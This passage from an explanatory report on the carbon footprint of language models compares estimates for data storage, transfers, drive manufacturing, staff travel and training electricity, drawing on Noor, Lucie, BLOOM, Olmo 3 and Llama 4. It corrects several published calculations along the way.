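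Hard drives also hold more than they used to. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, cites a 30 TB drive that draws 6.9 watts when idle and at most 9.5. For a whole storage system, including cooling and networking, it allows 1 watt per terabyte, or about 8.8 kWh a year. *Learning from the present for the future* (2024) estimates the energy use of a working archive in Jülich, Germany, which holds data from the LOFAR radio telescope on disk and tape. *Green BOA* (Doglioni, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of data compression, counts only the idle power of an 18 TB drive. But *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) still assumes 60 kWh per terabyte a year.

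| Estimate | Watts per TB | kWh per TB a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posani and colleagues | 11.3 | 99 | racks at peak power, cooling, copies |
| *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* | 6.8 | 60 | general figure for storage |
| Jülich archive, disk | 1.5 | 13.3 | servers and disks |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 1 | 8.8 | drives, cooling, storage network |
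| Doglioni and colleagues | 0.3 | 2.6 | one idle drive |
| Jülich archive, tape | 0.06 | 0.5 | tape libraries |

Part of this spread comes from differences in what each figure covers. Berthelot and Schien (2025), in *The Environmental Footprint of Data Storage*, argue that the footprint of a stored gigabyte depends on the type of drive, the number of copies, and whether the accountant divides a server's emissions by the volume of data it holds or by how often users read and write. For the electricity of hard drives, volume seems the better basis, because the drives spin whether or not anyone uses the data. McAllister, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2024), in *A Call for Research on Storage Emissions*, recorded a 61% rise in read and write requests on a cluster of hard drives at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, while the cluster's power use stayed constant.

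At 1 watt per terabyte and with two copies, storing Noor's files would take about 0.3 MWh instead of 1.7 MWh. This estimate assumes 2026 drives, which a 2022 project could not have used, but the true figure is probably still well below the published one.

The network figure is even older. Posani and colleagues updated the storage equipment but took their data on routers and switches from a 2011 study by Baliga and colleagues. They divided each device's power by the traffic it can carry, added up the devices along a typical route, and multiplied the total by six: two for redundancy, 1.5 for cooling and other overhead, and two because networks run at less than half their capacity. Routers in the core of the internet contribute about 60% of the result. Lakim and colleagues also cite Aslan and colleagues (2017) for the assumed average of 800 km between core routers.

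The result is 23.9 kilojoules per gigabyte, or 6.64 kWh per terabyte, not the 6.38 in Noor's account. Correcting this error adds only 0.07 MWh. Basing the estimate on equipment from 2011 probably matters more and makes it too high, but it is hard to know by how much. Using a single average also assigns the same energy per terabyte to a copy between neighbouring servers as to one between continents.

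Lakim and colleagues then apply Bahrain's carbon intensity to all the transfers, but the raw dumps went to the filtering servers in the Netherlands, the training text went to other sites, and the equipment along the way drew power from several grids. Bahrain's carbon intensity is also near the top of the world range. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* uses Turkmenistan, at 1,310 grams, as its high-carbon case. If the transfers were counted at the world average of 475 grams, which Lakim and colleagues give elsewhere, storage and transfers would emit 2.8 tonnes instead of 4.2. With the lower storage power as well, they would emit about 1.2 tonnes, or less than 4% of the project's total. The published 12% is therefore better read as an upper estimate for the electricity.

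### How LLMCarbon models the same line

*LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that predicts a model's carbon footprint before training. The researchers checked the storage part of the tool against Noor, entering 32.7 TB stored and 277.4 TB transferred over six months. The tool estimated 1.596 MWh for storage and 1.77 MWh for transfers, which together came within 3.6% of Noor's total.

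The tool's agreement with Noor's account confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence that either input is right, because the tool uses Noor's own inputs. For storage, it applies the same 11.3 watts per terabyte for 180 days. Its result differs slightly because it omits the short-lived web dumps and counts slightly fewer days. For transfers, it uses 1.48 watts per terabyte, which over 180 days comes to 6.39 kWh per terabyte, practically the figure in Noor's account.

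Expressing transfers in watts also distorts estimates for other projects. Moving a terabyte takes the same energy whether the project lasts six months or a year, but at a constant 1.48 watts the estimate for the longer project would be twice as high.

Faiz and colleagues did not calculate storage separately for the other models in their case studies. They took the ratio between training, inference, experiments and storage from a study of Meta's systems, according to *End-To-End Carbon Footprint Assessment and Modeling of Deep Learning*, a later description of the tool by Faiz, Jiang and Chen. Those storage figures therefore don't depend on how much data each developer kept.

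### Making the drives

Noor's account leaves out the manufacture of drives, and how much it misses as a result depends mostly on the type of drive. Hard drives store data on spinning magnetic discs, while solid-state drives (SSDs) store it in flash memory chips, which are much faster but take a lot of energy to manufacture.

Tannu and Nair (2022), in *The Dirty Secret of SSDs*, collected 94 manufacturer assessments of SSDs and found an average of 160 kg of CO2e per terabyte. They use 20 kg per terabyte for hard drives, based on 24 assessments. Large modern hard drives have a smaller footprint per terabyte. Doglioni and colleagues use 27 kg for an 18 TB drive, or 1.5 kg per terabyte.

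Estimates of the carbon emitted in making SSDs vary widely, which McAllister and colleagues attribute to differences between suppliers and technologies and to imprecise models. LLMCarbon assumes 18 kg per terabyte, a ninth of Tannu and Nair's average. Even so, SSDs account for 0.41 of the 0.64 tonnes it estimates for making the hardware for XLM, a Meta language model. With Tannu and Nair's average, the SSDs alone would account for 3.7 tonnes.

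These values give a rough figure for Noor, assuming two copies of each file and drives that last five years. Noor's share of the drives' embodied emissions would be about 10 kg with 18 TB hard drives, 135 kg using Tannu and Nair's value for hard drives, and 1.1 tonnes using their value for SSDs. The SSD figure is about a quarter of the 4.2 tonnes from electricity in Bahrain, but more than five times the 0.2 tonnes in France. Servers and racks would add more. At Azure, drives make up 55% of the embodied emissions of a hard-drive rack and 81% of those of an SSD rack.

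SSDs once used less electricity than hard drives, which partly offset their higher manufacturing emissions. Tannu and Nair compared 1 TB drives, assuming 1.3 watts for an SSD and 4.2 watts for a hard drive. Over five years, the hard drive still had lower total emissions, including manufacturing, at about 100 kg against 184 kg for the SSD. Since then, hard drives have grown to hold many times more data at similar power. McAllister and colleagues report that, per terabyte, Azure's SSD racks have about four times the operational emissions and ten times the embodied emissions of its hard-drive racks.

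SSDs can have a lower carbon footprint than hard drives when the work needs speed. Nibler and Ropars (2025), in *Carbon Footprint of Storage in Data Centers*, measured both running databases that look up many small items. The SSD systems had the lower footprint in most cases, because matching the speed of one SSD could take several hard drives. Hard drives did better when the work didn't need that speed or when the electricity was clean. Filtered web text that nobody reads for months is a good candidate for hard drives or tape. *Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025) puts tape's footprint at as little as 5.13 kg a year for 45 TB, including manufacturing.

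On the Jean Zay supercomputer, where Lucie trained, SSDs hold 16% of the storage capacity but account for an estimated 79% of the emissions from manufacturing the storage. Léobet and colleagues estimate that making 7.6 petabytes (7,600 TB) of SSD storage, including its servers, emitted 430 tonnes, and making 39 petabytes of hard drives emitted 111 tonnes. Spread over nine years, the total of 541 tonnes comes to 60.1 tonnes a year, or 14% of the 417.5 tonnes for the H100 section. A five-year life would raise this to 108 tonnes a year.

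All of Jean Zay's storage uses 935 MWh of electricity a year. At 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, that emits about 20 tonnes a year before cooling. If this figure covers the same drives as the manufacturing estimate, making the drives emits about three times as much as running them.

Lucie's share of the 60.1 tonnes is about 3 tonnes, well over a hundred times the figure for tokenisation. Léobet and colleagues allocate the centre's storage emissions by GPU-hours rather than terabytes, so a project with the same training time but a tiny dataset would also be assigned 3 tonnes. The figure therefore does not measure the emissions from storing Lucie's own data.

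### Larger datasets, checkpoints and downloads

Lakim and colleagues expected checkpoints to make up more of the storage total than text as models grew, because they thought the ideal dataset would grow more slowly than the model. Some developers have since enlarged their datasets much faster than that. Lucie has about half as many parameters as the largest Noor model but was trained on 15 times as many tokens.

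A checkpoint's size is proportional to the number of parameters. If a team saves one every 10 billion tokens and keeps them all, the number of checkpoints is proportional to the number of training tokens. Checkpoint storage therefore grows roughly with parameters times tokens, as training compute does. In Noor's account, checkpoint storage uses 0.7% as much electricity as training, and this ratio would stay about the same at any model size with the same checkpointing habits and hardware. Text storage grows only with the number of tokens, so it shrinks relative to training as models get larger.

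The absolute amounts can still be large. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would leave 1,500 checkpoints of 1.6 TB each, or 2,400 TB. Deleting most of them after the run would avoid nearly all of the later storage.

How long a team keeps its files may matter more than how many it has. Noor's account ends after six months. By its figures, another year of storage in Bahrain would use 3.2 MWh and add 3.8 tonnes of emissions, nearly as much as the original total for storage and transfers. Most of that would be for web text in languages Noor does not use.

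Compression is another option for files that aren't already compressed. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing*, reports that compressing data from its particle physics experiment often cuts storage by a factor of three or more, with compression taking 1 to 10% of the running time.

After a model is released publicly, much of the traffic occurs outside the project. Lakim and colleagues left this traffic out because they could not predict it, but they estimate that 10,000 downloads of the largest Noor model would move 260 TB and use 1.66 MWh, almost as much as all the project's own transfers. At the world average of 475 grams per kilowatt-hour, those downloads would emit 0.8 tonnes. A million downloads would emit 79 tonnes, more than twice Noor's published total.

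Each downloaded copy also takes up drive space. With Noor's inputs, storing a terabyte for 24 days uses as much electricity as moving it once. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* makes a similar calculation for ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train image-recognition models. It assumes that each of about 46,000 training runs left behind one 130 GB copy, and estimates that storing them for a year emits 160 tonnes of CO2e. The paper calls this a strict lower bound. That is doubtful, because a laboratory can use one copy for many runs and the paper's figure of 60 kWh per terabyte is several times the newer estimates for disk storage.

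## Researcher travel and staff

To count a project's travel, an accountant works from expense claims and calendars instead of electricity meters. The accountant lists every trip, with the route, the number of travellers and the cabin class, and decides which trips belong to the project. For flights, the distance is the great-circle distance, the shortest path between two airports over the earth's surface. An emission factor, in grams per passenger-kilometre (one person carried one kilometre), converts it to CO2e:

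flight emissions = travellers × distance × detour allowance × emission factor

The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (2026) recommends multiplying flight distances by 1.08 to allow for indirect routes and circling before landing. Its factors are for non-stop flights, so each leg of a connecting journey needs its own calculation. In *Estimating the carbon footprint of the GRAND Project, a multi-decade astrophysics experiment*, Aujoux, Kotera and Blanchard found that splitting a long-haul trip into two or three legs raised its emission factor by 5 to 10%.

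The emission factor should also match the year of travel. In 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero more than doubled its factor for international rail after replacing pre-pandemic data, while its flight factors changed by less than 10%.

Deciding which trips to count takes more judgement. A reasonable test is to include a trip only if it would not have happened without the project. Noor's flights count because the scientists flew to run training workshops and discuss the project. If someone works on two projects during one trip, the accountant has to divide the flight's emissions between them, for example by the days spent on each. Conference trips are harder to assign, because a researcher who presents one model there also recruits people and learns about other work. Lakim and colleagues counted no conference trips, though they expected such travel to add to the footprint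 of most papers once conferences met in person again.

### Noor's flights

Four scientists each made three round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi. Lakim and colleagues estimated 527 kg per person for each round trip, using the calculator of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. Twelve round trips come to 6.3 tonnes, but the paper reports 6.4 tonnes, or 18% of Noor's total. Its recommendations give the share as 20%, probably rounded.

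The UK factors give higher results. The table uses the UK factors for flights between two countries outside the UK, with a round trip of about 10,500 km and the 8% detour allowance. The last column adds each result to the 30.1 tonnes from the rest of the project.

| Cabin | Contrails and similar effects | Grams per passenger-km, before detours | One round trip | Twelve round trips | Share of Noor's total |
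|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | no | 59.6 | 676 kg | 8.1 t | 21% |
| Economy | yes | 101.0 | 1,145 kg | 13.7 t | 31% |
| Business | no | 172.8 | 1,960 kg | 23.5 t | 44% |
| Business | yes | 292.9 | 3,321 kg | 39.9 t | 57% |

The largest result is nearly five times the smallest, and at the largest, the twelve journeys emit more than all of Noor's computing, storage and laptops together. Lakim and colleagues do not state the cabin class, but their 527 kg works out at 50 grams per kilometre. This is closest to the first row, so their figure is presumably for an economy seat and excludes contrails.

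Several things could explain why even the first row is 28% higher than the ICAO figure. The detour allowance accounts for 8%. The UK factor is also an average over many routes, and emissions vary by aircraft. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's inputs imply 84 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre for a Boeing 787-9 and 113 for an Airbus A380, before dividing the emissions between passengers and cargo. That division could also contribute, since assigning 17% of long-haul emissions to cargo lowers the average passenger's figure from 99.6 grams to 82.5.

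Business class has a higher emission factor because the seats take up more of the cabin. The UK method counts a long-haul business seat as 2.9 economy seats and a first-class seat as four, based mainly on a 2008 review of seating at 16 airlines. This is an allocation rule, like dividing a supercomputer's emissions by GPU-hours. Floor space is a sensible basis because airlines decide how many seats to fit according to what passengers buy, even though someone who moves into an empty business seat hardly changes how much fuel the aircraft burns on that flight.

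The other large difference comes from the ways aircraft warm the climate besides emitting greenhouse gases. Contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft, trap heat. Nitrogen oxides from the engines change the amounts of ozone and methane in the air. To cover these effects, the department recommends multiplying carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7, but warns that this number is "subject to significant uncertainty".

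Part of the uncertainty is physical, and part comes from the choice of time period. A contrail disappears within hours or days, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a short period gives contrails more weight. The department reproduces estimates by Lee and colleagues (2021) for global aviation in 2018, which put total warming at 4.0 times that of the carbon dioxide alone over 20 years and 1.7 times over 100 years. A different measure, the effect on temperature 50 years later, gives a ratio of 1.0. With the 20-year ratio, Noor's flights in economy would come to 32 tonnes.

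The rest of Noor's account uses a 100-year period for CO2e, so 1.7 is the consistent choice. If the scientists flew economy, 13.7 tonnes is a better estimate of the flights' warming effect than 6.3. Neither figure includes emissions from extracting and refining the kerosene, for which the department publishes separate factors.

Noor's account also leaves out hotels. Climatiq's *Hotel stay* (2024), a copy of the UK government factor, gives 63.8 kg of CO2e per room per night in the Emirates. If each traveller stayed five nights per trip, the 60 nights would add 3.8 tonnes, more than half of the published figure for flights. This estimate is rough because the government notes that the underlying data are unverified and come mostly from large, more expensive hotels. Some of the nights may have been in Paris, because only three of Noor's six full-time scientists worked in France.

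### Laptops, offices and commuting

For staff electricity, Lakim and colleagues assume a 70-watt laptop and a 30-watt screen for each of six scientists, used eight hours a day for six months:

0.1 kW × 6 people × 1,007 hours = 604 kWh

The hours correspond to 126 working days. Lakim and colleagues round the resulting 604 kWh up to 1 MWh and assign a third of it to France and two thirds to the Emirates, although half of the scientists worked in each country. This gives 0.42 tonnes of CO2e. Splitting the unrounded 604 kWh equally between the two countries would give 0.2 tonnes. The published figure is about twice as high, but either figure is about 1% of the project's emissions or less.

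Manufacturing the laptops and screens probably emitted more than running them. Aujoux and colleagues put a 15-inch MacBook Pro's total emissions at 130 kg a year if it is kept for three years and 93 kg a year if it is kept for four and a half. That works out to about 333 kg for making the laptop and 19 kg a year for running it on average European electricity. The same calculation gives about 435 kg for making a screen. With the shorter lifetimes (three years for laptops and five for screens), six months' share of the manufacturing emissions for six laptops and six screens is 0.6 tonnes, three times the 0.2 tonnes from electricity.

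Noor's account leaves out office buildings. The UK factors for working from home give a rough idea of how much electricity lighting and equipment would use. They assume 140 watts for a computer, screen, phone and printer, and 10 watts for a lamp, which would come to 0.9 MWh for Noor's team. The UK method adds gas heating for half the year, but only for two thirds of home workers, because it assumes that someone else would have been at home anyway for the other third. In Abu Dhabi, air conditioning would matter more than heating and could easily use more electricity than a laptop.

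Lakim and colleagues don't count commuting either. Commuting made up only 1% of travel emissions in the GRAND project, but that share is a poor guide to other teams because many GRAND members flew between continents, and Aujoux and colleagues counted commuting in proportion to the time each person spent on the project, which was often a small part of the working week. If Noor's six full-time scientists each drove 20 km a day in a car emitting 150 grams per kilometre, together they would emit 2.3 tonnes over 126 days, more than a third of the published figure for flights.

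### What other research projects found

GRAND, a planned array of 200,000 radio antennas for detecting neutrinos, has much better travel data than Noor. Aujoux and colleagues asked the project's 67 researchers and engineers, who were based in several countries, to list their trips for it since 2015. A third replied. Their trips up to February 2020 emitted 170 tonnes, which Aujoux and colleagues multiplied by three to estimate 510 tonnes for the whole collaboration.

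Multiplying by three assumes that the people who didn't reply travelled as much as those who did. Respondents were about as involved in the project as the whole group, which supports the assumption. But members who spent more than 30% of their time on GRAND emitted over three times as much as moderately involved ones. There were only about 22 replies, so a few frequent flyers who didn't reply could change the total considerably.

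Visits to the antenna site in western China were the largest source of travel emissions. Aujoux and colleagues put a return flight from Paris to Dunhuang, the nearest airport, at 1.7 tonnes. That is more than three times Noor's figure for Paris to Abu Dhabi, though the direct distance is only about 30% greater. Connecting flights probably explain some of the difference. The choice of emission factor probably explains much of the rest, since Aujoux and colleagues averaged four databases, at least one of which includes contrails. They cite earlier work in which the choice of database changed results up to fivefold. Noor's team did not use GRAND's flight emission factors.

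Travel's share of GRAND's emissions falls as the experiment grows. In the prototype stage, travel is the second-largest source after digital technologies, and in the middle stage it is about a third of the total. For the final stage, Aujoux and colleagues assume at least 400 members, each emitting 1.1 tonnes a year for meetings, conferences and visits. They also assume ten times as many site visits as before, emitting 513 tonnes a year. Travel would then account for about 950 of 13,400 tonnes a year, or 7%. *Estimate of the carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures* (2022) cites a total of 147,220 tonnes for all three stages, which last 25 years.

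*How to Assess the Carbon Footprint of a Large-Scale Physics Project* (2021) points out that travel grows with the number of people in a collaboration, while hardware and data grow with the size of the experiment. Computing in a language model project is comparable to the antennas in that experiment. A team can train a model with a hundred times more computing without hiring a hundred times more people, so travel's share of the footprint falls.

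The evidence on conferences comes mostly from other fields. Aujoux and colleagues cite studies in which large astronomy and geophysics meetings emitted roughly 3,000 times as much in person as online. They also cite an estimate that a video conference emits 7% as much as a meeting in person. The results may differ so much because people cross oceans for large conferences and travel less far for ordinary meetings. Even at 7%, holding one of Noor's three rounds of meetings by video would have saved about 2 of that round's 2.1 tonnes. Aujoux and colleagues also estimated that 180,000 emails sent for GRAND emitted only 74 kg in total.

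Less evidence is available for machine learning. Lakim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Skiles and colleagues on how moving conferences online changed their footprint and who attended, but do not use it to estimate conference travel for Noor.

Researchers may be more willing to cut travel than their flying suggests. Aujoux and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of researchers in France by Labos 1point5, a French research collective that studies the carbon footprint of science, almost two thirds said they were ready to fly less to conferences and meetings. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, particularly since young researchers often feel that their careers depend on meeting people. The GRAND team estimated that holding every second collaboration meeting online, or gathering people at one site per continent, would cut the emissions from those meetings by a factor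 of 1.5 to 2.

### Whether a model's footprint should include travel

Most carbon accounts of language models omit travel without explanation. Lakim and colleagues argue for including it because the project they assessed caused the flights, the flights were a significant part of its emissions, and their share grows as electricity gets cleaner.

Travel can be counted even though it depends on how a team is organised and has little to do with the model. Noor's scientists could have trained the same model without flying if they had all worked in one building, but they could also have lowered its emissions by training it in France, and nobody leaves out the electricity for that reason. The case for leaving travel out is stronger when the purpose is to compare models, because a reader choosing between two models learns little from how often their developers met. Comparisons should therefore list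 travel on a separate line that readers can remove.

Another objection is double counting, since employers may already report staff travel in Scope 3. *Travel*, part of the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's guide to measuring emissions, puts commuting in Scope 3, and the UK factors put business flights there too. As with rented computing, the overlap is a problem only if someone adds the project's account to the employer's.

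Commuting and laptops are harder to justify including than flights. Without Noor, its scientists would presumably have worked on something else and used similar computers, but the flights between Paris and Abu Dhabi would probably not have happened. An account of the difference a project made should therefore include the flights and leave out most of the commuting. If the aim is instead to divide all of an employer's emissions among its projects, the account should include both.

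Lucie's total of 21.1 tonnes is small enough for travel to matter, but Léobet and colleagues had no data on staff activity. If Lucie's developers had flown as much as Noor's, the total would be 30% higher, based on the same ICAO figure. Lucie's developers belonged to a French consortium and could have made many of their trips by train, so travel probably added much less.

Leaving out travel makes little difference for a large project. Noor's flights would be about 0.15% of the 4,251 tonnes for Olmo 3, or just under 1% in business class with contrails counted. For travel to equal a tenth of Olmo 3's total, its developers would have had to make about 370 round trips between Paris and Abu Dhabi in economy class, counting contrails, or about 800 using the ICAO figure.

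## The final training run

Training the four Noor models emitted an estimated 23.8 tonnes of CO2e, nearly four times as much as the flights. The hard part of such an estimate is finding out how much electricity the training used. An accountant can calculate this from the number of operations required, from the GPUs' running hours and rated power, or from power readings taken during the run. Power readings are the most reliable, but outsiders rarely have them and often have to use the number of operations.

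### Counting operations

A common approximation, which Lakim and colleagues take from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), is:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

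For the largest Noor model, the calculation is 6 × 13 billion × 150 billion = 1.17 × 10²² operations. The team trained on A100s, the Nvidia GPUs before the H100. Lakim and colleagues observed about 100 trillion useful operations per second (100 teraFLOP/s) on each GPU. Dividing the operations by this speed gives 117 million seconds, or 32,500 GPU-hours, which the paper rounds to 33,000.

The speed is the least reliable input. An A100 can theoretically reach 312 teraFLOP/s, which would give only 10,400 hours, but in practice GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Lakim and colleagues note that their chips were performing about 150 teraFLOP/s, presumably because the software repeats some calculations to save memory. The formula doesn't count repeated work, so 100 teraFLOP/s is the right speed to divide by.

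Olmo 3 provides a test because Morrison and colleagues publish its GPU-hours. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens needs about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula and took 1.05 million H100-hours, so each GPU averaged 305 teraFLOP/s. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 299. *Hugging Carbon* assumes that an H100 reaches 45% of its theoretical maximum of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 445. At that speed, the larger model would have needed 719,000 hours, 32% fewer than it took. Meta reports a higher speed than Olmo 3's, 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it trained with less precise numbers that chips can process faster.

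The formula needs adjusting for some designs. *Hugging Carbon* gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier, depending on the architecture, and uses 6 by default. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only those. GPUs running such a model also exchange more data, which slows them down, so *Hugging Carbon* adds 50% to its estimates for these models.

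### GPU-hours and rated power

A developer who has logged the GPU-hours can skip the operations and multiply the hours by the GPU's rated power and the PUE. Meta used this method in *LLaMA*. Lakim and colleagues add a share of the server's central processors. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, and each of Noor's servers in the Emirates holds eight of them plus two processors of 280 watts each, which adds 70 watts per GPU. With the data centre's PUE of 1.5, the largest model used:

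32,500 hours × 0.47 kW × 1.5 = 22.9 MWh

The same calculation for the whole family gives:

| Model | Operations | GPU-hours | PUE | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.17 × 10²¹ | 3,300 | 1.35 | 2.1 MWh | 0.13 t |
| 2.7 billion | 2.43 × 10²¹ | 6,800 | 1.5 | 4.8 MWh | 2.9 t |
| 6.7 billion | 6.03 × 10²¹ | 17,000 | 1.5 | 11.8 MWh | 7.1 t |
| 13 billion | 1.17 × 10²² | 33,000 | 1.5 | 22.9 MWh | 13.7 t |
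| Total | 2.13 × 10²² | 60,100 | | 41.6 MWh | 23.8 t |

The team trained the smallest model on MeluXina in Luxembourg, at 60 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, and the other three in the Emirates, at 600 grams. The Emirates cluster therefore accounts for 23.7 of the 23.8 tonnes. Training all four models on MeluXina would have emitted about 2.3 tonnes.

The line for the smallest model contains a small error. MeluXina's servers have two processors for every four GPUs, so each GPU's share of processor power is 140 watts, not 70. Correcting this raises the electricity use from 2.1 to 2.4 MWh but adds less than 20 kg of CO2e.

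A more important weakness is that Lakim and colleagues calculated the GPU-hours from the formula, not from logs, so their total leaves out time lost to crashes, restarts and slow starts. If the GPUs ran for 10% longer than the formula implies, training emitted another 2.4 tonnes.

### Measuring the power

A GPU's rated power is the most it should draw for long periods, which is 700 watts for an H100. Real consumption is usually lower, and it falls each time the system saves a checkpoint. For example, an H100 that drew 620 watts for 95% of a run and 100 watts for the rest would average 594 watts, 15% below its rating. For the 2025 OLMo account, Morrison and colleagues logged the GPU power of one server in each run and scaled it up to cover the other servers.

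In Olmo 3's pretraining, the GPUs averaged 620 to 649 watts, so assuming 700 watts would have overstated their electricity use by 8 to 13%. The error can be much larger for other kinds of model. *OlmoEarth* (2025) describes a model for satellite images whose developers sampled GPU power about every 25 milliseconds. Pretraining used 1,933 kWh over 5,240 GPU-hours, or 369 watts per GPU including the data centre's overhead. That is little more than half of what Olmo 3's H100s drew before overhead, although OlmoEarth used B200s, which are newer and more powerful. Uptime Institute also doubts that training keeps GPUs fully busy, and puts average utilisation at "probably closer to 70%".

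Leaving out the rest of the computing equipment causes an error in the opposite direction, which PUE doesn't correct. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.74 from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that a whole server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that switches and other computing equipment outside the servers add another 14% (1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74). With a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour at the GPU becomes 2.09 kWh for the data centre.

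*Hugging Carbon* makes a much smaller allowance, adding 20% to the GPU power plus 350 watts per server for fixed equipment and networking. For a server with eight H100s at an assumed 600 watts each, the multiplier is 1.27.

The table shows four methods applied to the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. All four use a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. The estimate from operations uses *Hugging Carbon*'s speed and power assumptions and does not allow for lost time.

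| Method | Computing power per GPU | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From operations | 764 W | 659 MWh | 219 t |
| GPU-hours × rated GPU power | 700 W | 882 MWh | 293 t |
| GPU-hours × measured GPU power | 649 W | 818 MWh | 272 t |
| GPU-hours × measured GPU power × 1.74 (published) | 1,129 W | 1,423 MWh | 472 t |

The published figure is more than twice the estimate from operations. Measuring GPU power changes the result by only 7%, while the multiplier for other equipment changes it by 74%, so precise GPU readings are not enough to make the total precise.

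The multiplier is uncertain. Epoch AI derived it from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems at peak load, but Olmo 3 trained on H100s in ordinary eight-GPU servers. Processors and network cards may also draw well below their specified maximum when the GPUs do most of the computing. But this other equipment certainly used some power, so the true figure probably lies between 818 and 1,423 MWh. A meter on the server's power supply would have narrowed that range far more than sampling the GPUs more often.

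### BLOOM

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, did measure a whole system. Their paper, first posted in November 2022, was the first attempt at a broader footprint of a large language model. BLOOM trained for 118 days on 384 A100s, which comes to 1.08 million GPU-hours. Their estimate for this run, without the experiments before it, has three parts:

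| Source | Electricity | Emissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power | 433 MWh | 24.7 t | 49% |
| Idle power | 257 MWh | 14.6 t | 29% |
| Manufacturing | – | 11.2 t | 22% |
| Total | 690 MWh | 50.5 t | 100% |

Dynamic power is the extra power that equipment draws when it runs the training code. Idle power is the power that the equipment and the infrastructure around it draw whether or not the code is running. The manufacturing figure is based on an assumed life of six years for the servers and GPUs.

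Luccioni and colleagues measured the power draw of the A100 section of Jean Zay in three states to find its idle power. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. They multiplied the combined idle power of 91 kW by the run's roughly 2,820 hours to get 257 MWh.

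The 433 MWh for dynamic consumption is 1,082,990 GPU-hours times the A100's rated 400 watts, and does not use the measured dynamic power. Both the rated power and the 64 kW measured for idle servers include what a GPU draws when idle, so the total counts some electricity twice. The measured 200 kW over 2,820 hours comes to 564 MWh, not 690. If that measurement covers the same servers that trained BLOOM, electricity emitted 32 tonnes instead of 39, and the total with manufacturing is about 43 tonnes instead of 50.5.

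The measurement also helps check Noor's account. Jean Zay's servers drew 173 kW during training, or 451 watts for each of BLOOM's 384 GPUs, close to the 470 watts that Lakim and colleagues assumed for the same type of chip. By using rated GPU power, they seem to have made up for leaving out memory, fans and network cards. Applying Epoch AI's multiplier to the A100's rated power would give 696 watts, which looks too high for this older hardware.

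Published figures for BLOOM's training emissions differ in what they include. The 24.7-tonne figure covers only the GPUs. Applying a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 30 tonnes, which Luccioni and colleagues use to compare BLOOM with other models. Comparing the broader figure of 50.5 tonnes with another developer's GPU-only figure overstates BLOOM's relative emissions. Morand and colleagues, who estimate training footprints from sparse public data, got 220 tonnes for BLOOM, mainly because they assumed a different location and electricity mix. Their method gives 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, close to a reference estimate of 12,000 to 15,000.

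With PUE included in both figures, GPT-3's training emitted about 18 times as much as BLOOM's, though the two models are almost the same size. GPT-3 used about 2.5 times as much electricity, and its grid was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive. Most of the difference therefore comes from the low-carbon French grid used to train BLOOM.

### What model cards disclose

Many developers who report training emissions do so on a model card, a page describing a released model. Meta's card for its Llama 4 models of 2025, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces in part, gives these figures:

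| Model | GPU-hours | Power per GPU | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 700 W | 1,354 t | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 700 W | 645 t | 0 |
| Total | 7.38 million | | 1,999 t | 0 |

The market-based figure is zero because Meta claims to match its electricity use with renewable energy, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. The location-based figure is more informative, but readers can only partly check it. Multiplying the GPU hours by 700 watts gives 5,166 MWh, which implies 387 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. The card describes the 700 watts as peak power adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but 700 watts is also the H100's unadjusted rating, so it is unclear whether the 387 grams include a PUE adjustment.

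Meta's method also leaves out the power drawn by the rest of the server. At the 1,129 watts per GPU that Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3's larger model, the total would be about 3,200 tonnes.

Hugging Face gives developers a field for emissions on each model's page and, in *Displaying carbon emissions for your model*, asks them to state the location, the hardware and whether the figure covers pretraining or fine-tuning. *Hugging Carbon* found the field completed in only 2,422 of about 2.1 million repositories in August 2025, or roughly one in 870. In March 2026, the Green Web Foundation had a trial version of a searchable directory of the models with completed fields, which by then numbered more than 2,500.

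Popular models are somewhat more likely to have a usable emissions figure. Of 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads, 292 (5.6%) have one. But only 54 state the training region, 15 the electricity used and 5 the carbon intensity, so hardly any of the published totals can be recalculated.

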